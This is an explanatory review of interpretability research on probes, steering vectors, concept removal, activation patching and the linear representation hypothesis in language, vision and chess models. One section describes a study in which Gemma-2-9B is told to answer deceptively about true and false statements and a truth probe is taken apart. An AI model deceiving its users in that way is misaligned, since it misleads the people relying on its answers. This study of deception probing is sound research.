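A stricter test checks whether an edit has different effects in different situations, as a real change of value would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), a language model works through a puzzle and writes down the state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit inside the network but left the written text unchanged. If the network computes from the edited value, its next state should be the one that the upcoming move produces from the flipped bit.

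The edits worked in 80% of cases for one version of the puzzle and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When Shih and colleagues changed the upcoming move, the network's next state changed to match. An edit that only favoured one answer could not have done this. The Othello edits pass a similar test, because the same change to a disc makes different moves legal on different boards.

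Shih and colleagues then examined steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a hidden state to change a language model's behaviour. They gave each model a prompt with scrambled examples of a task and added a vector built from prompts with correct examples. A Qwen model had to change verbs to the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English to Spanish. In the table, 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as replacing the last token's hidden state, at the chosen layer and every later one, with the hidden state from the correct prompt.

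| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

"Natural size" is the size of the difference between the hidden states for the correct and scrambled prompts. The full vectors were typically 77 times this size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They changed the answers, but not by recreating the state the model reaches when it performs the task normally.

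The steering vector's direction mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen. Vectors of the same length in other directions scored at most 0.085 in Llama, but three of them scored between 0.612 and 0.665 in Qwen, higher than the vector meant for the task. The success of Qwen's steering vector is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents changing verbs to the past tense. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so these results don't show how often other directions work as well as the intended one.

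### Steering that works only on average

Many steering vectors are also unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, the steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states for answers that showed the behaviour and those for answers that didn't. For many behaviours, adding the vector had the intended effect on average, but the size of the effect varied across questions, and on some questions the vector had the opposite effect.

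Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If half of them are (1, 2) and the other half are (1, −2), for example, their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either. Steering also worked better when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If so, a failed edit along one direction doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept, because the model may represent it in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

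## Experiments that remove or swap a concept

Changing a concept's value in a hidden state tests whether the concept's direction is enough to change the output, while removing the concept tests whether the output depends on it. Changing the value can alter the output even when removing the concept does not, because the network may have another way to produce the same output.

### How removal and swapping work

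Removing a single probe direction can leave a second copy of the concept in place. In the earlier two-unit example, if the first probe used only the second unit, the copy in the first unit would remain for another probe to detect. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the removal. The researcher fits a linear probe, subtracts the component along its direction from every hidden state, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer. For a concept with many labels, each round removes about one direction per label, so INLP can delete much of the hidden state.

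Swapping, usually called activation patching, takes its replacement values from another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, then repeats the target run with one part of its hidden state overwritten:

h_i(target) ← h_i(source),

where i is the chosen part, such as one token, one square of a chessboard or the output of one attention head. Barez and colleagues present removal as the test of whether information matters and patching as the test of whether it is sufficient, but a swap can test either. Copying from an input the network gets right into one it gets wrong tests whether that part is enough to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the network can do without it.

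### Properties that the task could not use

Researchers turned to such experiments partly because probes kept finding information that did not help networks do their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier work had found that probes could read the tense of the main verb from such networks. Ravichander and colleagues trained new networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of pairs with no restriction on tense.

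The restriction made almost no difference. In one type of network, probes read tense with 82.8% accuracy after restricted training and 82.9% after ordinary training; guessing would score 50%. The results were similar when the researchers allowed only singular subjects (78.8% and 79.5%) or only singular objects (75.5% and 76.1%).

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors before ordinary training, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, restricted and ordinary training gave almost the same scores. In an artificial task, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden states. These probes were small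 neural networks rather than linear ones, so the experiments test whether information can be decoded at all, not specifically whether a linear probe can decode it.

### Amnesic probing

Those experiments were designed so that tense was useless. When a property might help, researchers have to test whether the network relies on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last hidden state and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, the word itself was visible in the input, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before any properties were removed.

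The experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to show how much accuracy would drop after any removal of that size. The second gave the network the true labels for the removed property and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could explain the drop.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
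|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries show the clearest difference between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. Probes read them far more accurately than the 59% they would get by always giving the most common answer, but removing them did not reduce word accuracy at all. Removing parts of speech did much more harm than removing random directions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to measure it well.

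The first row is weak evidence because the hidden state has only 768 numbers, and removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything in it. Adding the labels back restored word accuracy only to 73.8%.

In a second version, BERT had to guess hidden words from their context. Removing the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, its guess changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final". The smaller drop on nouns makes sense if BERT uses the part of speech to narrow its choice, because English has few conjunctions but many nouns.

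### Removal that does less damage

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests with methods that remove only one direction per label. For each label, mean projection removes the direction given by the difference between the average hidden state for that label and the average for all other labels. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the concept. After either method, a new probe was only about as accurate as always guessing the most common label.

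| Word accuracy after removal | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

BERT seems to need all three properties, since removing equally few random directions left accuracy at about 94%. But it needs them much less than the INLP results suggested. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell by 85 percentage points with INLP, but by only 7 to 15 with mean projection or LEACE. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the labels back after either of these two methods, accuracy recovered to about 97%.

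The values used to replace a removed representation can also cause damage. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a language model to choose chess moves after a series of "latent thoughts", hidden states that the model receives back as input in place of written reasoning. Replacing these thoughts with one fixed vector, or with noise of the same size, did not detectably change how often the model played legal moves. Deleting them lowered the share of legal moves slightly. But setting them to zero cut it from 61% to 9%, and from 48% to 1% in a version of the model from before reinforcement learning. An experiment that only zeroed the thoughts would have suggested that the model depended on what they contained.

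### A vision model that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with swaps in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count up to ten squares and rectangles. The transformer divides an image into patches and holds a token for each. It computes its answer from an additional summary token, called CLS.

One experiment used an image with objects A and B and another with only A. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first run into the second changed the model's object count from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. A looks the same in both images, so its token must have carried information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes on object tokens recovered the total count poorly at these layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but swapping object tokens no longer affected the model's count.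 Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping it changed the count only in the final layers.

The network's design explains part of this. After the last attention step, object tokens can no longer pass information to the CLS token, so they cannot affect the output, whatever they contain. In the middle layers, attention can still add information to the CLS token and so override a swapped count.

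It is more surprising that a weakly decodable token can change the answer. A swap replaces everything in the token, including information that no weighted sum can extract. The low probe scores may also be partly due to a lack of data, because Huang and Chang had only 750 training images for tokens of 768 numbers. But some swaps suggest that the tokens held only a partial count. When the source image had four objects and the target only one, copying that object's token raised the answer to 2, and copying two more tokens as well never raised it to 4. The researchers saw the general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network.

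### Taking a truth probe apart

Swapping a whole token doesn't identify which part of it matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues looked for smaller parts in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) by splitting a probe's direction into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. At layer 20, a single direction w separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

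The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ aligns with the probe's direction w. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one, which they estimated from gradients. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how many answers changed and how far the probe's reading moved.

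| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed its output about three times as much as features high in both rankings, but they changed half as many of the model's answers, so alignment with a probe is a poor guide to which features the model uses.

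Given the first row, the dissociation is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Tiwari and colleagues selected those features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, which depends on both how active a feature is and how closely it aligns with the probe direction. That set changed the most answers, even though they selected it without using any information about the model's answers. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers. The direction therefore does affect the answers, and the mismatch arises mainly when researchers ignore how active its features are.

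Removal also did not make the model more truthful. In one test of 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Of the model's 710 original "True" answers, 86 (12%) changed to "False", while 4 of its 90 "False" answers (4%) changed to "True". The imbalance is therefore much smaller in rates than in raw counts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, report a sharper separation for toxicity in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any prompt. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word in every prompt and hardly affected the score. For truthfulness, removing the features that contributed only to the score lowered it less and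 changed the next word in 25% of prompts.

However, the next word in these prompts may not depend on toxicity. One example is a neutral report that quotes an abusive message and then continues with what the platform did. A model could represent the abuse without using it to predict that word, and still use it for another purpose, such as refusing a request.

### Knowing that Paris is in France

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared how well they could read and control relations such as "Paris is part of France". For each larger category, they computed a direction in the hidden states of its members. They measured reading by accuracy, the share of items whose category they could identify from these directions. To measure control, they subtracted the direction for France from the hidden state of "Paris" at every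 layer, added the direction for Germany, and checked whether the model then rated Germany above France.

| Model | Persons: accuracy / control | Organisms: accuracy / control | Locations: accuracy / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.55 |

In Qwen3 14B, the categories of persons and organisms are easy to read but hard to change. The low control scores show that the directions for these categories fail to change the model's answer. The model must still have some way of using these relations, because the researchers kept only items for which it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly.

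The method for finding directions also affects the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from an ordinary linear classifier gave an accuracy of 0.55 and a control score of 0.35. Sakata and colleagues derived their directions from how the model computes the category from the item, and these gave 0.75 and 0.56. Random changes of the same size almost never worked (0.0014). When the researchers fitted the method to one subject area and applied it to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but the control score dropped sharply.

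### Looking ahead in Leela

In chess, swaps have provided evidence of look-ahead, which is more complex than a property of the present board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero transformer without search. It has a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so they could swap one square's state at a time. The network normally also receives earlier positions, but they fine-tuned a version that receives only the current board. As *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains, this makes it easier to create altered boards for swapping.

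They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about the later rook move should affect the network's current choice.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change is more likely to matter only to a player who sees the tactic. They then copied the hidden state of one square at a time from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board, and measured how much the log odds of the right move fell. The log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to the move.

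The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. In between, the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, was often the most important. Swapping it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, such as rooks. Blocking the links that carry information away from the third move's landing square in these heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces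 had little effect.

A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. This probe multiplies values from two squares, so it shows that the future move can be decoded, but not that a linear probe could do it. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

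### Solutions that Leela finds and discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues repeated these experiments on the puzzles described earlier, which Leela solves in an intermediate layer but then gets wrong. The same squares mattered in the same order, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single link in layer 12 had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other links in that head.

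In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward part of the network, which processes each square separately, was usually what demoted it. The researchers blame a preference for safe play, which grows with depth. Early and middle layers give more weight to moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers give more to the player's own safety.

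When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave 93.1% of its weight to the right move on average, so the training objective did not favor the safer move. Such positions are probably rare or absent in training, where the safer move is usually better.

Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats recovered most of the discarded solutions. In a general set of puzzles, it also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore work partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles whether or not the network had already found the solution.

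### Why reading and control come apart

When a probe can read a concept but removing the concept has little effect, the removal may have been incomplete. INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, then probed the layers that followed. Accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than usual, because enough information remained for later layers to make part of speech linearly readable again.

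The probe may also have found a direction that merely correlates with the concept, in which case deleting it would leave the concept in place. Conversely, deletion can make an unused concept look important if it removes a correlated property that the network does use. For example, removing a word's grammatical role might also remove its position in the sentence, because the two are correlated. Returning the true labels helps to detect this second error, since the labels can't restore the other property.

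Third, the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last hidden state did no harm in the main experiment, but when BERT had to guess masked words, removing them from layers 5 to 7 reduced its accuracy. BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries by the last layer. This could also explain why edits fail in the late layers of the Othello model, where the board is readable.

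Finally, the network may hold more than one copy of the concept. INLP can find additional linear copies in the hidden states it processes, but swapping the concept at one square or token leaves any copies elsewhere intact. Later layers may also restore the concept, as they did in Othello-GPT.

### When a removal changes nothing

If removing a concept doesn't change a network's output, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, since it may be using a second copy. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model during factual recall, another attention layer had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model families and sizes, though it was incomplete.

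Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation happens because removing a signal also removes later reactions against it, not because the network responds to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron reacts to it by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first neuron's signal also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2.5 rather than 4.

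To test this, they varied the strength λ of a neuron's signal instead of only deleting it. At λ = 1 the signal has its natural value, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has the value from a matching input with the opposite answer. If a later part switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay level and then jump. If it was responding all along, its contribution should follow a straight line,

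E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a negative γ means that it opposes the signal. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In these models, a small effect from removing a neuron can therefore hide a larger direct contribution.

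A null result is more convincing when later layers can't compensate for the removal. Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last hidden state, and its accuracy didn't change. Only the output step follows that state. It scores each word by a weighted sum, so it can't recover phrase boundaries from nonlinear traces or from other tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that the output step didn't need phrase boundaries, but it doesn't rule out that earlier layers did.

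## What "linearly encoded" claims and why it might hold

Researchers use the word "linear" for several different claims, which partly explains the gap between reading a concept and controlling it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but none can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover that concept.

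Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the network, layer, concept and inputs for every claim, and whether the claim is about how a representation forms or about whether the network uses it. These details still don't settle what "linear" means. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects.

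### Planes, directions and added vectors

Suppose two inputs differ only in one yes/no concept. Let h be the hidden state for "no" and h′ the one for "yes". Each claim below must hold for all such pairs with the same w, b and v, but α may vary between pairs.

| Claim | Formula | Two steps from "no" to "yes" that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A plane separates the values | w·h + b < 0 < w·h′ + b | (0, 0) → (1, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0) |
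| The value varies along one direction | h′ − h = αv, with α > 0 | (0, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (3, 1) |
| The change always adds the same vector | h′ − h = v | (0, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (1, 1) |

The top row shows that a concept can be separable without having a direction. Suppose the concept is "three rather than two". The step from two to three is (1, 1) for pictures of digits and (1, −1) for pictures of fingers, and these steps are at right angles. A probe that checks whether the first number exceeds ½ is still always right. But if a researcher learned the step from digits and added it to the state for two fingers, (0, 1), the result would be (1, 2). The probe would classify this as "three", but the network's state for three fingers is (1, 0).

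Even if turning on a concept always adds the same vector, the concept may not be readable. If a layer holds a single number that is the sum of two yes/no concepts, turning either one on always adds 1, but a value of 1 could come from either. The sign of α matters too. In Othello-GPT, turning a white disc black moves the hidden state in opposite directions along one line depending on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can't read the colour.

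### Two and three in 46 vision models

Real networks show the same mismatch. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision models on ten concepts. For the change from two to three, they used images of handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and scattered dots. Within each type of image, they paired pictures of two with pictures of three so that the paired hidden states were as close as possible, then took the difference between the two states in each pair. They measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average difference, either from the same type of image or from another type. They used randomly drawn pairs as the baseline.

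Across all models and concepts, 99.1% of comparisons within one type of image beat the baseline, but only 52.2% of comparisons between types did. The table gives the cosine similarities for the step from two to three in three models. The first model was trained on category labels, and the other two were trained to match images with captions.

| Model | Same type of image | Different types |
|---|---|---|
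| Supervised vision transformer | 0.45–0.59 | 0.05 or less; 8 of 12 comparisons no better than random |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 |

The supervised model has a fairly consistent step from two to three within each type of image, but the steps for different types point in almost unrelated directions. A single probe could probably still separate two from three in all four types. For example, if the steps for digits and fingers were (1, 0) and (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 1) would respond equally to both.

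Beating random pairs is a weak test, and no model in the table comes close to adding the same vector every time. Some of the shortfall is noise, since two handwritten digits also differ in style and thickness, but this affects both columns and so doesn't explain why the scores drop between types. The drop also depends on the concept. Comparisons between types beat the baseline 99.3% of the time for dog versus horse and 94.6% for young versus old, but only 18.3% for dry versus wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a dog keeps its shape in a photograph and a sketch, whereas the more abstract concepts look different from one subject to another. Models with more consistent steps within one type of image also tended to have more consistent ones between types.

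### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Probe weights and added vectors both have one number per entry of the hidden state, but Yao and colleagues show that they change differently when the entries are rescaled. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, changing a concept adds v = (1, 1) to it, and a probe has weights w = (1, 1). If we double the first entry and halve every later weight that multiplies it, the network's output stays the same, while the added vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe's weights become (½, 1). Changing the concept still raises the probe's output by w·v = 2, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.8.

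If an invertible matrix A turns each hidden state h into Ah, then v becomes Av, while the probe weights w become the inverse transpose of A times w. Measuring the angle between v and w, or adding w to a hidden state, therefore assumes a particular geometry. Nanda and colleagues added probe directions to hidden states in Othello-GPT and the edits worked, but the probe's accuracy alone didn't guarantee that they would.

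In an attention head, the problem goes beyond the choice of units. The head compares two vectors, a query and a key, by their dot product. A matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries, so networks that compute exactly the same function can have different angles between their keys. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network, but they ask researchers who want to generalise to check that the angles stay the same across training runs.

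### Arguments for linear codes, and what the theorems cover

The most common reason to expect linear codes is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, the part of each layer that follows attention computes

MLP(h) = (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h) W_down,

as Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write it. Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. Each row of W_gate and W_up reads the hidden state just as a linear probe does, so a neuron can immediately use a concept that lies along a direction.

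This is an argument from convenience, and the formula also weakens it. Since SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, two of these neurons can compute the product of two stored quantities exactly. The layer would therefore need only one extra neuron to compute a concept encoded as such a product, which no linear probe can read.

Another argument is based on the residual stream. Since every layer adds to it, a natural design is for each concept to have its own direction, with the hidden state as the sum of all the active ones. Later layers could then read a concept by taking a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, as long as the directions don't overlap much. But addition alone doesn't force a layer to give each concept its own direction, because the layer can add any vector, including one that depends on a concept in a complicated way.

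The theorems concern only the last layer. A language model gives each possible next word a score h·u, where h is the last hidden state and u is a vector for that word. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. It follows that

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h·(u_queen − u_king).

The log odds between the two words are therefore a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, whatever the network has learned. The same holds for the log odds between two moves in any chess network that computes move probabilities this way from a single linear layer.

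Lee, Canby and colleagues describe two sets of theorems that build on this setup. Park and colleagues defined concepts by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and proved that reading a concept and changing it correspond to the same direction if angles are measured in a suitable way. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under a simplified model of how text is generated, softmax and the usual training objective encourage linear structure.

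Neither result covers the middle layers, where experiments usually find the clearest linear codes, and nobody has explained this mismatch. One clue about the cause comes from Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes. They found linear relations between words that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The survey leaves open whether this correlation is causal.

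### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and likewise the months. Up to scaling and rotation, day number d lies near

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

Two weighted sums are enough to read this position, so Engels and colleagues still call the code linear in the sense that it lies in a plane. It isn't linear in the stronger senses, because the number of the day doesn't vary along one direction, and the vector that moves one day forward turns by about 51° with each step. A straight line can still separate any one day from the other six, so a probe for "Tuesday" would work.

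To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" They moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. These models can therefore get the day or month named in the question from the circle alone. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, so it can hardly be using them for this arithmetic.

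A model can take a month's position on the circle as input and still compute the answer by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state at layer 18 into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and never answered with a month. The circle for the resulting month could be read reliably at the final token only from layers 22 to 25 onward, after the model had computed the sum.

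Llama still uses circles for the sum itself, but with different periods. Probes fitted on ordinary addition recovered cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for the sum n, with periods T such as 2, 5 and 10. Editing these values moved the answers to month, weekday and hour questions towards the chosen sum. However, the edits had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so this result is weaker evidence about normal computation than the copying experiments.

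Engels and colleagues had also reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the hidden state towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states arranged in a circle. Clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the hidden state along the circle towards the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for an event. Moving it the same distance out of the circle's plane, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Fitting a smooth circle through the seven days therefore doesn't show that the model uses the positions between them.

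### A code that stores order by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that departs further from linearity than the circles, which still fit in a flat plane. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep everything they remember in one hidden state. The networks read up to nine symbols, chosen from 30, and then had to repeat them in order.

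A linear code would use a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. The smallest networks instead seem to use the same directions for every position, but at a different scale for each. As a rough analogy, the number 0.472 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 at three different scales. Multiplying it by a fixed weight can't isolate the 7, but the 7 is easy to find after subtracting 0.4. Csordás and colleagues compare the networks' code to an onion whose layers have to be peeled off one at a time.

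The researchers tested the linear and onion descriptions by changing symbols in the hidden state and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. For the linear code, they swapped a position's directions with those from another sequence. For the onion code, they subtracted the old symbol's vector, scaled for its position, and added the new symbol's vector at the same scale.

| Numbers in the hidden state | Linear edit succeeds | Onion edit succeeds |
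|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

Editing the onion code changes what the small networks repeat, so they evidently use it. This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all networks, though these networks are tiny and their task is simple. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard said they knew of no nonlinear code with a demonstrated causal role in a large pretrained language model.

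Both kinds of edit work in the largest network, so a successful edit doesn't show that its description of the code is the only correct one.

### When any network fits any algorithm

These edits are part of a framework called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm's intermediate variables and looks for a part of the hidden state that plays the role of each. For example, an algorithm that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation might have a variable for whether the objects in the first pair are the same. The researcher sets that variable to its value from another input, makes the corresponding swap in the network's hidden state, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

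A variable rarely occupies its own units, so the researcher first applies an invertible map φ to the hidden state, swaps some of the resulting numbers and then maps back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's entries taken from φ(h_source)).

A common method restricts φ to rotations and reflections and learns the one that makes the most swaps succeed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

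- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

Roughly, φ can act as a lookup table that in effect carries out the algorithm. Since each hidden state comes from only one input, the swapped numbers can determine what the algorithm would output after the swap. The inverse map then only has to send them to a hidden state that produces that output, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

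The theorem doesn't cover random networks, which usually fail the last condition, but Sutter and colleagues also tested them. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear φ, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their success rate rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

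### The work that linearity does

Just as a powerful probe can compute a concept by itself, a flexible enough φ can compute the algorithm by itself. Interventions have the same problem because φ determines what they do. A rotation is too simple to compute most algorithms, so a successful swap after a rotation is stronger evidence that the network computes the algorithm.

This restriction can hide real codes. Linear swaps failed completely on the smallest recurrent networks, even though these had learned the task. But if researchers allow any φ, they learn nothing from success. Sutter and colleagues also point out a circularity, since a test that assumes linear codes seems unable to establish that networks use them. This worry is only partly justified, because such a test can fail. The linear edits by Csordás and colleagues went from 0% success in the smallest networks to 100% in the largest,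 so their success is evidence of a linear code. But it can't rule out another code in the same network, as the onion edits showed.

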